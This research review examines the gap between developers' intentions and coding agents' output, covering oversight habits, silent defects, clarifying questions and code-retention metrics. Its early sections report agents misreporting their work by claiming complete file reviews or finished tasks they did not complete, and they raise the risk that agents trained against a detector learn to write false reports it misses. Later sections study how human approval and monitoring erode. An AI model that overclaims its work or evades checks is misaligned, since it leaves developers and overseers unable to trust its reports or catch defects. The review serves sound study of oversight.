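Transluce's results suggest that newer Claude models may oversell less often. The judge found overselling in 54.5% of sessions with Sonnet 4.5 and 39.6% with Sonnet 4.6. The rate was 34.5% with Opus 4.6 and 17.4% with Opus 4.7, though the last figure comes from only 46 sessions. People used the models for different tasks, and Transluce warns that comparisons between models are unreliable.

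In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review the same collections of files, including software projects and mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. The files fitted within each model's working memory. The researchers then checked each agent's actions to see which files it had read, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

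In 67.9% of runs, the agent failed to meet this generous standard for at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, its report was misleading because it either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention that it was incomplete. The results for the two main model families, ordered from least to most capable, show completion and honest reporting separately.

| Model | Reviews that covered every file | Misleading reports, all reviews | Misleading reports, incomplete reviews |
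|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 62% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 40% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 75% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 74% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 56% | 95% |

The most capable model in each family gave fewer misleading reports than the least capable, mainly because it completed more reviews. When models left a review unfinished, the more capable ones weren't reliably more likely to disclose it. In a follow-up experiment with the same six models, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often models in either family gave misleading reports of incomplete work.

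This supports the argument better than any trend in the logs, because every model did the same task. False reports become less common as tools improve, but the remaining failures are about as likely as before to come with a false report.

The false reports also hid missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file.

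The exact rates don't apply to ordinary coding. The experiment had only five scenarios, which Smyth and colleagues made demanding partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. An agent asked to add numbered pages to one list has far fewer chances to skip something.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that contradicted the record, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. Carelessness alone would also lead some agents to report failure on work they had finished. The numbers are small, but this pattern suggests that something pushes agents towards claiming success.

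### How training could reward a false report

Smyth and colleagues describe two ways this push could arise. In the first, the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing claim to have finished. Suppose an agent reviews 30 of 50 files. If the grader sees only the report, "I reviewed all 50 files" may score higher than "I reviewed 30 and ran out of time", and training will then favour the false report.

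In the second case, the grader never scores a false report higher than a true one. The training tasks are so easy that the agent always finishes them, so doing the work and claiming to have done it always go together. The agent therefore can't learn from training which of the two to aim for, and the difference appears only when someone gives it a task so long that it leaves some of the work undone.

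Training can make this worse because it often gives a whole attempt a single score at the end. If the tests pass, training reinforces everything the agent did, including any constraint it broke and any check it falsely reported.

Some direct evidence supports the first account. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 94% of the reviews they left incomplete. The new training plainly wasn't enough, though the models might have done even worse without it.

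The idea that training explains the wider pattern in the logs is still a hypothesis. Tang and colleagues say only that current rewards "may" favour working code and confident completion over obedience and honest reporting. A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one with rewards for accurate reports and one without, and compare them on the same tasks. Yang and colleagues propose a similar experiment.

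They have also built a tool that could supply such rewards. Their detector checks each claim in a report against the record of the agent's work. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same underlying model found only 60% when the researchers just asked it to look for unfaithful claims. If rewards from such a detector work, training could reduce false reports, as it already seems to reduce faulty code. But Yang and colleagues warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector might instead learn to write false reports that the detector misses.

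## The case that developers see less of the gap because they check less

Baumann and colleagues found that users typically caught agents' errors only when they actively inspected the output. If developers inspect less than they used to, the logs will show fewer corrections even when the code is no better.

As tools improve, developers have less reason to check the output, because each check finds fewer problems. Suppose a proper check of a finished task takes ten minutes. The average checking time per mismatch found is 20 minutes when half of all tasks contain one, but 200 minutes when only one task in twenty does, and many people will reasonably decide to spend that time on something else. Developers may also check less because there is more to read, since an agent that writes ten times as much code leaves ten times as much to review.

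Corrections can fall because the code improves or because developers check it less carefully, and the results for the software's users are very different. In this invented example, corrections halve in both cases.

| Per 100 tasks | At first | If the code improves | If attention falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatches | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Share the developer notices | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Corrections | 30 | 15 | 15 |
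| Mismatches left in the code | 10 | 5 | 25 |

The leftover mismatches can also spoil later work. For example, a developer who never opened the list might next ask for a link to page 7, which an infinite scroll doesn't have. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten agents on requests that build on an agent's own earlier code. When agents started from verified code, the code they left was nearly as good a base for further work as the developers' own, within four points for every model. Every agent, however capable, failed far more often when it started from unverified code.

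### What changes as users gain experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that people used automatic approval in Claude Code more often as they gained experience with it. At the time, the tool asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

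Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts the same interpretation, that oversight changes form rather than disappearing.

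The Decoder, a news site, reported that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Even experienced users interrupt only 9% of turns. About a third of interruptions supply missing context or corrections, so if that share holds for experienced users, they step in for this reason in only about 3% of turns. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic itself notes.

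It is also unclear how much any one person changed. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

Anthropic also looked at agents that its customers had built on its models, and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People therefore seem to be less involved in the work that is hardest to check afterwards.

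Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Both figures could improve if developers checked less. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and a session can look successful because nobody checked the result.

Less checking probably can't account for the whole doubling. On very hard tasks, many failures show up as crashes or failed tests, which appear in the session whether or not the developer is paying attention.

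### Almost every request gets a yes

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of individual permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. If the two figures are comparable, the share of requests that users turned down fell by more than half.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Most agent requests are harmless, such as running the tests, so a user who studied every request would still approve nearly all of them. But the easiest requests should be disappearing from the count. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. The remaining requests should be more doubtful and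 the people answering them more careful, and both changes should lower the approval rate.

Some developers admit that they check less carefully than they used to. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee said that careful approval defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

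Their attention is selective, though. In the same survey, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic tested this selective attention by planting a request that people should have refused. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

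The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command wiped the files. A poor human score also helped Anthropic's case for a product change. The same post announced that Claude Code would, by default, rely on an automated check instead of asking for each approval, and that check blocked 89% of the same commands. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The 13.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often developers would catch a dangerous command in their own work.

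The drop from 17% to 5% is more informative, because the artificial setting was the same throughout. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to plant the command. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly people who click quickly, some of the drop reflects that habit rather than fatigue.

Salerno and colleagues describe a separate experiment by Yan with a similar result. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action did. Participants set most of these rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the action came up.

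Reading approval prompts more closely doesn't always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports, and in 31 of them users had approved prompts that gave them too little information, such as a command without its effect on their files.

### Supervision by exception

Developers who approve routine requests with little checking may do so on purpose. In supervision by exception, the developer lets the agent continue unless something looks wrong and saves their attention for a few important points, mainly the plan and the result.

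The best evidence that users don't approve plans by reflex comes from the same Anthropic post that reported the 97% figure. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time.

Reviewing a plan is also a good way to catch a misread request. If a developer asks for "pagination" and wants numbered pages, but the agent plans to load more items as the reader scrolls, the developer can reject the plan before the agent writes any code. The permission requests that follow, perhaps to run tests or install a package, may all be harmless, and the developer could study every one without discovering the mistake.

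Developers may reject a plan because the agent misunderstood them, but also because they want to add a requirement or have changed their minds. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's finding, across 400,000 sessions, that users made most of the planning decisions and left most of the execution to the agent.

Developers describe their own habits similarly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, 57% of whom said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned risky commands. These developers step in mostly because the agent's work differs from what they intended, and less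 often because of the kind of danger that Anthropic planted.

Many experienced users seem to want this arrangement. In *Hedwig* (2026), a study of how much independence to give coding agents, 11 of the 21 people surveyed preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers handed routine checks to other agents and kept chosen points for human inspection. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 people, concluded that experienced developers plan before implementing and validate everything the agent produces.

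That last finding is hard to extend to late 2026, when agents write far more code. Also, 13 of the 21 developers in the *Hedwig* survey worried about subtle bugs that pass review, which supervision by exception is worst at catching.

### Approving an action and verifying the code

Approving an agent's action, such as deleting a folder, is different from verifying the code it writes. The 97% approval rate and the planted command suggest that many users would approve a harmful action, but they are poor evidence about whether the same users would notice an infinite scroll when they opened the page.

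In auto mode, Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside the project without approval, because the developer can review those edits later in the project's version history. Catching a misread request then depends on checking the plan beforehand and reviewing the edits afterward.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully are not reliably careful about approving its actions. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can be sensible, so the 61% are not necessarily careless. But we can't infer from approval rates how well developers check code.

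There is some direct evidence that people check code less over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that as reviewers gained experience, they approved more of agents' pull requests and commented less, though the code may also have improved. Interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) suggest one reason. When developers ask an agent to fix a problem, it may change other parts of the code too, so they feel they have to read everything again. To avoid that, they may be tempted to let a small mismatch pass.

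### Defects that give no sign

Supervision by exception works only if the developer can tell that something is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) tested this in a laboratory with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two because of a defect, and passed the checks in the other two despite being wrong. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

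One of these silent defects was a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A developer could catch this by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking that the balance came to zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed 51% in the second round. In 79% of the cases where the defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

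Participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, for example by running the code or questioning the agent. But they produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35, and in five of those they failed to see what it meant. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

This complicates the argument that developers see less because they check less, since they can also check as much as before but look in the wrong place. As tools improve, the obvious failures presumably disappear first, so a higher proportion of the remaining defects are like the missing refund. Developers would then catch a smaller share of mismatches with the same effort.

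A visible failure seemed to sharpen people's attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, it is a problem for supervision by exception, because better tools produce longer runs of correct work between failures.

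Experience with agents didn't help participants catch silent defects either, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from agent experience. Dissanayake and colleagues also report that the share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. The tasks were short and the defects artificial, and developers who know their own project may do much better.

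### How much falling attention could explain

Attention would have to drop a lot to explain the fall in corrections by itself. Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell 39%, from 5.4 per session to 3.3. If every intervention were a correction and the number of mismatches had stayed the same, a developer who used to notice 80% of mismatches would now notice 49%. In the logs that Tang and colleagues studied, objections may have fallen from about 19 to 7 per 100 turns over 15 months. Attention could explain all of that fall only if the share of mismatches the same developer noticed had dropped from 80% to below 30%.

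Judging by the laboratory results, rates that low are possible for silent defects. They are much less likely for the mismatches in the logs, many of which are obvious, such as an instruction the tool didn't follow or a feature that doesn't work.

Corrections also fell in SWE-Together, where the simulated user couldn't become less attentive. Opus 4.8 needed 13% less correction than Opus 4.6. Corrections fell much more among Anthropic's staff, but the models, tasks and ways of counting all differ, so the difference can't be attributed to inattention.

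A more direct test would take finished sessions from an older and a newer tool, matched for type of work, and have independent reviewers look for mismatches that developers let through. If the newer sessions contained more such mismatches, the fall in corrections would overstate any narrowing of the gap.

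## How much of the gap begins with an incomplete request

Independent reviewers would also find mismatches that they couldn't fairly blame on the tool, because the developer left out a detail that mattered. For example, a developer who writes "Add pagination to the orders list" hasn't said whether they want numbered pages.

A more capable agent may find the answer in the project's other lists. If nothing there shows which kind the developer prefers, the agent has to ask or guess, however well it codes. If the developer has never thought about it, there is no answer to find until they see something on the screen. The case for a shrinking gap is strongest when the project contains the answer and weakest when the developer has yet to form a preference, because even a perfect programmer might then deliver something the developer wants to change.

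### The same tasks with the details held back

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, tested how much worse agents perform when the details arrive late. It used 25 tasks with complex instructions from each of three existing benchmarks. In the original versions, the agent receives complete instructions in one message and works alone. In the new versions, a language model plays a developer who has the full instructions but opens with a short, vague request and approves any reasonable plan. Once the agent commits code, the simulated developer inspects the files and raises one problem at a time, such as a function with the wrong name, until it is satisfied. The original tests then grade the final code.

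The researchers modelled this developer on the most common type of user in the SWE-chat sessions, a terse senior programmer who leaves the coding to the agent and then nitpicks the details.

| Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved in conversation | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 41% |
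| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | 12% |

In conversation, the strongest models lost about half the successes they had with full instructions, more than the weaker ones did. Opus 4.8 led Sonnet 4.6 by 29 points with full instructions but by only 8 in conversation. Conversation also raised the average cost of a GPT-5.5 run from $2.78 to $9.84.

Sonnet's small loss is uncertain, because each model attempted the full-instruction version only once and 2.5 points is about two tasks. Results also depend on which model plays the developer. Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of tasks with Opus 4.7 in that role and 30.7% with GPT-5.5.

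### Why the scores fell

Missing information explains little of this drop, since the simulated developer had usually supplied the requirements by the end. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful runs. About a third of the labels were for programming errors, and another third were for requirements the developer had stated earlier but the agent never built. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up 14%. Only 12% involved requirements the simulated developer had never mentioned, which is a fault in the simulation. The agents mostly struggled to write correct code while keeping track of requirements that arrived one by one.

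The researchers also tried a more forthcoming simulated developer, who gave the requirements when asked. GPT-5.5 then solved 29.3% of tasks instead of 25.3%, and Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% instead of 22.7%. Both models still scored far lower than they did with full instructions, so releasing details slowly accounts for only a small part of the loss.

Training can improve how agents handle requirements that arrive in stages. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes training models on multi-turn coding conversations. The larger of the paper's two models improved from 37.2 to 50.6 on programming problems specified over several turns, while its score on single-turn problems stayed at about 61. This part of the gap should therefore shrink as model developers train for requirements that arrive in stages.

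Better models also identify more of the user's goals from a brief request. Raghavendra and colleagues compared each agent's first plan with the full list of goals, and the best models' plans covered more than 80% of them. On one task, matching imported authors to existing records in a library catalogue, GPT-5.5's plan scored 96 out of 100 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored 19. Gemini's plan left out two things the opening message had asked for, merging new identifiers and reporting conflicts, so its low score was partly due to missed instructions and not only to a failure to infer unstated goals.

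Newer models can recover well from an unclear first request when fixing bugs. In *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a test of 72 bug-fixing tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 25.0% in one turn and 80.6% within eight, while GPT-6 Astra went from 12.5% to 81.9%. The first-turn figures are low partly because 22 of the tasks contain a second bug that the user raises only later. On the other 50, these two models needed only 0.2 to 0.4 fewer turns per task when a simulated user always described the problem clearly and identified the cause.

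Results on larger projects depend much more on the user. In *SWE-Journey*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 30 long tasks with different simulated users. The code passed 78.5% of the tests for the requested features when the user was a software architect, but 23.0% when the user couldn't code. When the researchers supplied every requirement at the start, the 11 models they compared did worse than with the architect but better than with any other user.

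Incomplete requests explain only part of the 55-point difference. The architect also tested the work thoroughly and reported what was wrong, while the non-coder changed direction and checked nothing. Anthropic's finding that novices succeed less often than experts doesn't separate these causes either.

### How developers specify their work

In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how real developers make requests, using 11,579 editor sessions from September 2024 to March 2026. A language model labelled the purpose of each of the developers' 74,998 messages. In only 5.9% of messages, developers asked for something new. In 24.8% they asked the agent to change or refine existing code, and in 7.2% they told it that the code ran but did not do what they wanted. Tang and colleagues conclude that developers rarely specify a complete task at the start and instead refine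 it as they see results.

The low share of new requests doesn't prove this by itself. Much of programming is changing existing code, so even a complete and careful request to change an existing function counts as refinement. Also, 58% of the sessions had three messages or fewer, which leaves little room for a specification to emerge gradually.

The messages themselves are better evidence. A third were 50 characters or shorter, and some, such as "Nope, still gray.", make sense only as a reaction to what the agent had just done. Two-thirds of the projects had a single contributor, who had no colleagues needing a written specification, so such short messages may be less common in companies.

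### Failing an intent or helping to form it

Some refinement responds to a failure by the agent, as when one developer in these sessions asked why it wasn't following a file of preferences. Two other developers wanted something new. One asked to convert the project back to a library it had used before, and the other had added a field on the server and wanted the interface updated to match.

When output conflicts with a developer's unstated preference, it fails their intent only if they already had that preference when they made the request. Suppose they ask for pagination with no particular kind in mind, see numbered pages, and realise that their customers would rather scroll. The agent has helped them find out what they want, and the gap opened only after it delivered the pages. If they had wanted scrolling all along, the agent would have failed their intent, though the log could look the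 same.

The logs therefore give only a rough idea of the balance between new wishes and failures. Tang and colleagues report that 43% of the messages correcting a missed intent were also labeled as refining code. Excluding that overlap, users refine code without saying that the agent missed the point in about 22% of all messages, three times the share in which they do say so. Some of the 22% will also be corrections, since "use numbered pages" can be a polite complaint. New wishes therefore probably outnumber failures by less than three to one.

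Better tools could even increase this kind of refinement. If a working version takes five minutes to build, developers have more reason to try something before thinking everything through. Someone who tries three kinds of list will ask for more changes than someone who specifies one, but may be happier with the result. Discovering a preference late can waste work, though. If a developer switches to scrolling after the agent has built links to individual pages, the agent must redo that work, when a rough sketch might have revealed the preference earlier.

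Clients often seem able to supply missing details early. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between clients and programmers on the freelance marketplace Upwork. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The clients probably knew many of these already or worked them out once they started talking, though the records don't show when the coding began.

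### What clarifying questions achieve

Li and colleagues turned 100 of these jobs, each worth at least $4,000, into a test of how well agents ask questions. The agent receives an incomplete request, can question a simulated client without limit, and then builds the software without further help. The researchers ran two of the cheaper models in three ways, with questions, without questions, and with the full requirements supplied at the start.

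| Tasks solved | No questions | Questions before coding | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

In the table, Luna failed 94 of these tasks without asking questions and 25 with the full requirements, so missing information in the request accounts for 69 of the 94 failures, or nearly three-quarters. When it asked questions, it still failed 51 tasks, and about half of those failures would disappear if it had the full requirements.

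That share is high partly because the agent had to find out how to run the program and what format its output should take. A client might accept a reasonable guess that fails the tests.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found a smaller effect when they removed details from bug reports. Success fell from 43.8% to 23.7%, so the missing details account for about a quarter of the failures on the incomplete reports. The share in everyday work depends on how much developers leave out, which neither experiment measured.

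More capable models generally uncovered more of the client's hidden requirements, so progress helps with unstated wishes too. But of the nine models that Li and colleagues tested, even the best fully uncovered only 54% of these requirements, and the worst 34%.

Asking early also worked much better than asking along the way. Luna's success rate fell from 49% of tasks to 26% when it could mix questions with coding, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that agents confuse their old assumptions with the client's newer answers. That would also help explain the forgotten requirements in SWE-INTERACT.

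### What the questions cost

Asking more questions doesn't always help. In the bug-report experiment, GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per task. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a much smaller model to ask only about details that matter and that a user could plausibly know, and it achieved the same success rate with an average of 3.0 questions. Users can usually say which web address appears in an error message, for example, but not what is happening inside the program's cache. Beyond a certain point, extra questions often brought no improvement or made results worse, because irrelevant answers got in the way.

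These figures count questions but don't measure the effort of answering them, because GPT-5 played the user. For a real developer, that effort depends heavily on when the question arrives. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers needed 10–15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30–60 minutes during architecture or security work. A question asked seconds after the request should disrupt the developer much less, since they are still thinking about the task.

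Agents also have to recognise when a question is worth asking. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that interaction with the user improved results on incomplete requests by up to 74%, but that models struggled to tell incomplete requests from complete ones. Frequent questions aren't essential to a good result. In SWE-Journey, Claude Opus 5 asked for input on 55% of turns and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19%, yet they passed almost the same share of tests (52.2% and 51.5%).

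### One request, three responses

Suppose a developer types "add pagination to the orders list" and wants numbered pages. The agent may guess correctly or assume they want infinite scroll. It can build its best guess, ask which kind they want, or show a plan that names its choice and wait for approval. The times below are invented and allow five minutes to check finished code, two to read a plan and one to write an answer or correction.

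| Response | Turns if the guess is right | Turns if it is wrong | Developer's time if right | Developer's time if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 1 | 2 | 5 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Ask | 2 | 2 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Show a plan | 2 | 2 | 7 minutes | 8 minutes |

A wrong plan would take three turns if the agent showed the corrected version for approval before building it.

Guessing never takes more turns than the alternatives, but a wrong guess requires an extra build and an extra check. With these times, asking takes the developer less effort than guessing if the agent would guess wrong more than one time in six. Showing a plan takes less effort than guessing if the agent would guess wrong more than 40% of the time. Both thresholds fall if the developer also has to wait an hour for each build.

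As agents get better at guessing, they have less reason to ask about any one detail, but larger tasks give them more reason to ask because more details are left open. An agent that guesses each of ten details correctly 90% of the time will get all ten right only 35% of the time. In SWE-Clar, GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of individual requirements but delivered everything the client wanted in only 67% of tasks.

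Asking looks better than showing a plan in this example, but an agent can ask only about details it identifies as uncertain. A plan can still reveal a mistake the agent hasn't detected, such as interpreting "pagination" as infinite scroll. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that, among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked for, 59% wanted it to check in when it departed from the original plan.

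The table also assumes that the developer notices a wrong guess. If they don't, the wrong guess takes one turn and looks the same as a right one.

A developer who has no preference yet may answer a question with only "not sure, your call". A quick working version is more useful in that case because it gives them something to react to. The experiments with simulated users can't show how well agents do this, because the researchers fixed the requirements before the first message, even for users who appear to change their minds.

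## How much AI-written code developers keep

Researchers have measured how much of an agent's code developers keep in thousands of real sessions. This share is a flawed measure of the gap between intended and delivered output, because developers discard experiments that worked and keep code they never checked, but it does show what they did with the output.

### From the agent's first line to the commit

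The usual measure for autocomplete was the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions a programmer accepted, typically by pressing Tab. This measure works less well for an agent, which edits the files itself and may rewrite a function several times before anyone looks at it.

For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues start from the previous commit, replay the agent's edits in order, and mark each line as either old or written by the agent. They then compare the result with what the developer committed.

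Suppose an agent writes 1,000 lines for the orders list, rewrites 100 of them itself, and 600 reach the commit. Coding efficiency is then 60% (600 of 1,000), and the code survival rate is 67% (600 of 900).

Both figures can understate how useful the code was. If the developer moved 60 of the missing lines to another file, the method counts them as lost, although the program still uses them. Counting them as kept would raise coding efficiency to 66%. A line also counts as lost if the developer renames a single variable in it.

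Other choices in the calculation raise the figures. It excludes sessions where none of the agent's lines reached the commit, which were 22.7% of sessions in the April 2026 release. In many of these, the agent may only have explained code or managed the project's history, but if it wrote any code, the developer kept none of it. The calculation also excludes sessions whose lines can't be matched clearly to a commit. After these exclusions, 48.6% of the April sessions remained.

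### Half of all prompts

The September 2026 release of SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories. Coding efficiency, the share of agent-written lines that reached a commit, was 59.4%. In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of prompts and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Agents asked a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

The 50.2% can include prompts where the agent did nothing wrong, because Baumann and colleagues define pushback broadly. Their labelling instructions count a developer who decides on second thought to skip the tests as correcting the agent. Tang and colleagues used a narrower definition and found only 5.1 misalignment episodes per 100 turns at the command line, in sessions that came mostly from the same collection. They counted departures from what the developer had wanted, which excludes a plain change of mind, and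 several complaints could belong to one episode.

The labels are also rough. In the April release, the language model that labelled pushback agreed with the final human labels on 79% of 100 sampled prompts. Two people labelling independently agreed with each other 94% of the time.

Measuring pushback also covers work that produces no code, such as explaining existing code, which was the most common specific request in April (19% of prompts).

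### What changed between April and September

| | April release | September release |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | About 6,000 | Almost 18,000 |
| Repositories | 205 | 707 |
| Share from Claude Code | 85% | 69% |
| Coding efficiency | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Coding efficiency, vibe coding | 59.0% | 65.0% |
| Coding efficiency, collaborative | 38.2% | 55.9% |
| Pushback, Claude Code only | 39% | 45.7% |
| Interruptions, Claude Code only | 5% | 4.5% |
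| Turns with a clarifying question | 1.4% | About 3% |

In collaborative sessions, the agent wrote some of the committed lines but less than 99% of them.

Coding efficiency rose by 15 points in five months. SWE-chat adds new sessions to its existing ones, so the rise between the older and newer sessions may have been larger. If the April sessions make up a third of the September total and still average 44.3%, the newer sessions must average about 67%.

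The growth of vibe coding explains little of this increase. Judging from the overall figures, vibe coding sessions carried about 29% of the weight in the April average and 38% in September. If only that weight had changed, coding efficiency would have risen from 44.3% to about 46%. Most of the increase took place within collaborative sessions.

Claude Code's falling share can't explain much either. Even if developers kept 20 percentage points more of other agents' code than of Claude Code's, a drop in its share from 85% to 69% would raise the overall percentage of code kept by only about 3 points.

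The change in projects is a much more serious problem, because at least 502 of the 707 repositories weren't in the April release, and their developers may work differently or give agents easier tasks. Those differences could account for the whole increase. The comparison is consistent with better tools, but a fair test would follow the same developers in the same projects from one model to the next.

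Pushback and interruptions together rose from 44% to 50% between the releases. Within each release the rates stayed fairly stable over time, so agents probably didn't get worse, and the rise may come mostly from the new projects. But there is no sign of the fall one might expect if developers were keeping more code because agents understood them better.

The two trends are compatible because pushback is measured in messages and coding efficiency in lines. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines in each of ten turns, and the developer pushes back on five of those turns, discarding 80 lines each time. They keep 600 of 1,000 lines, or 60%. If a newer agent writes 200 lines per turn and the developer still discards 80 lines in each of five turns, they keep 1,600 of 2,000 lines, or 80%, while the pushback rate stays at 50%.

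Developers sometimes object to what an agent is doing before it has written any code to discard. In April, 32% of interrupted turns ended at this point, just as the agent was moving from planning to implementation.

### Why vibe coders keep more

Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions to over 50% in eight months. In the September release, developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in vibe coding sessions, compared with 55.9% in collaborative sessions. The agent may have written better code in the vibe coding sessions, or developers may have reviewed it less closely.

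Part of the difference between vibe coding and collaborative sessions could come from how they are defined. If a developer rewrites enough of the agent's lines by hand, the agent's share of the commit falls below 99% and the session counts as collaborative, so vibe coding sessions necessarily contain few such rewrites. Deleting the agent's code doesn't have this effect, because deleted lines aren't in the commit. In the April release, developers deleted 31% of the agent's lines in vibe coding sessions and 47% in collaborative ones. Deletions therefore accounted for 16 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups, and the definition can explain at most the other five.

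Vibe coders do seem to pay attention. In April they objected about as often as other users did, and Baumann and colleagues classed 47% of vibe coding sessions as those of "expert nitpickers", people who keep a stable goal and make precise corrections. Vibe coders also typed more per committed line, which may have made what they wanted clearer to the agent.

However, a developer can object to what a program does without reading its code. In April, requests for work on the visible part of websites and apps drew pushback on 75% of prompts, the most of any topic. People may be pickier about appearance, but visual mistakes are also the easiest to see. A vibe coder could complain about misplaced buttons and still commit hundreds of lines of code without reading them.

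Vibe coders may also discard less code because they change their goals less often. Baumann and colleagues found that users changed their overall goal in 5% of vibe coding sessions and 10% of other sessions.

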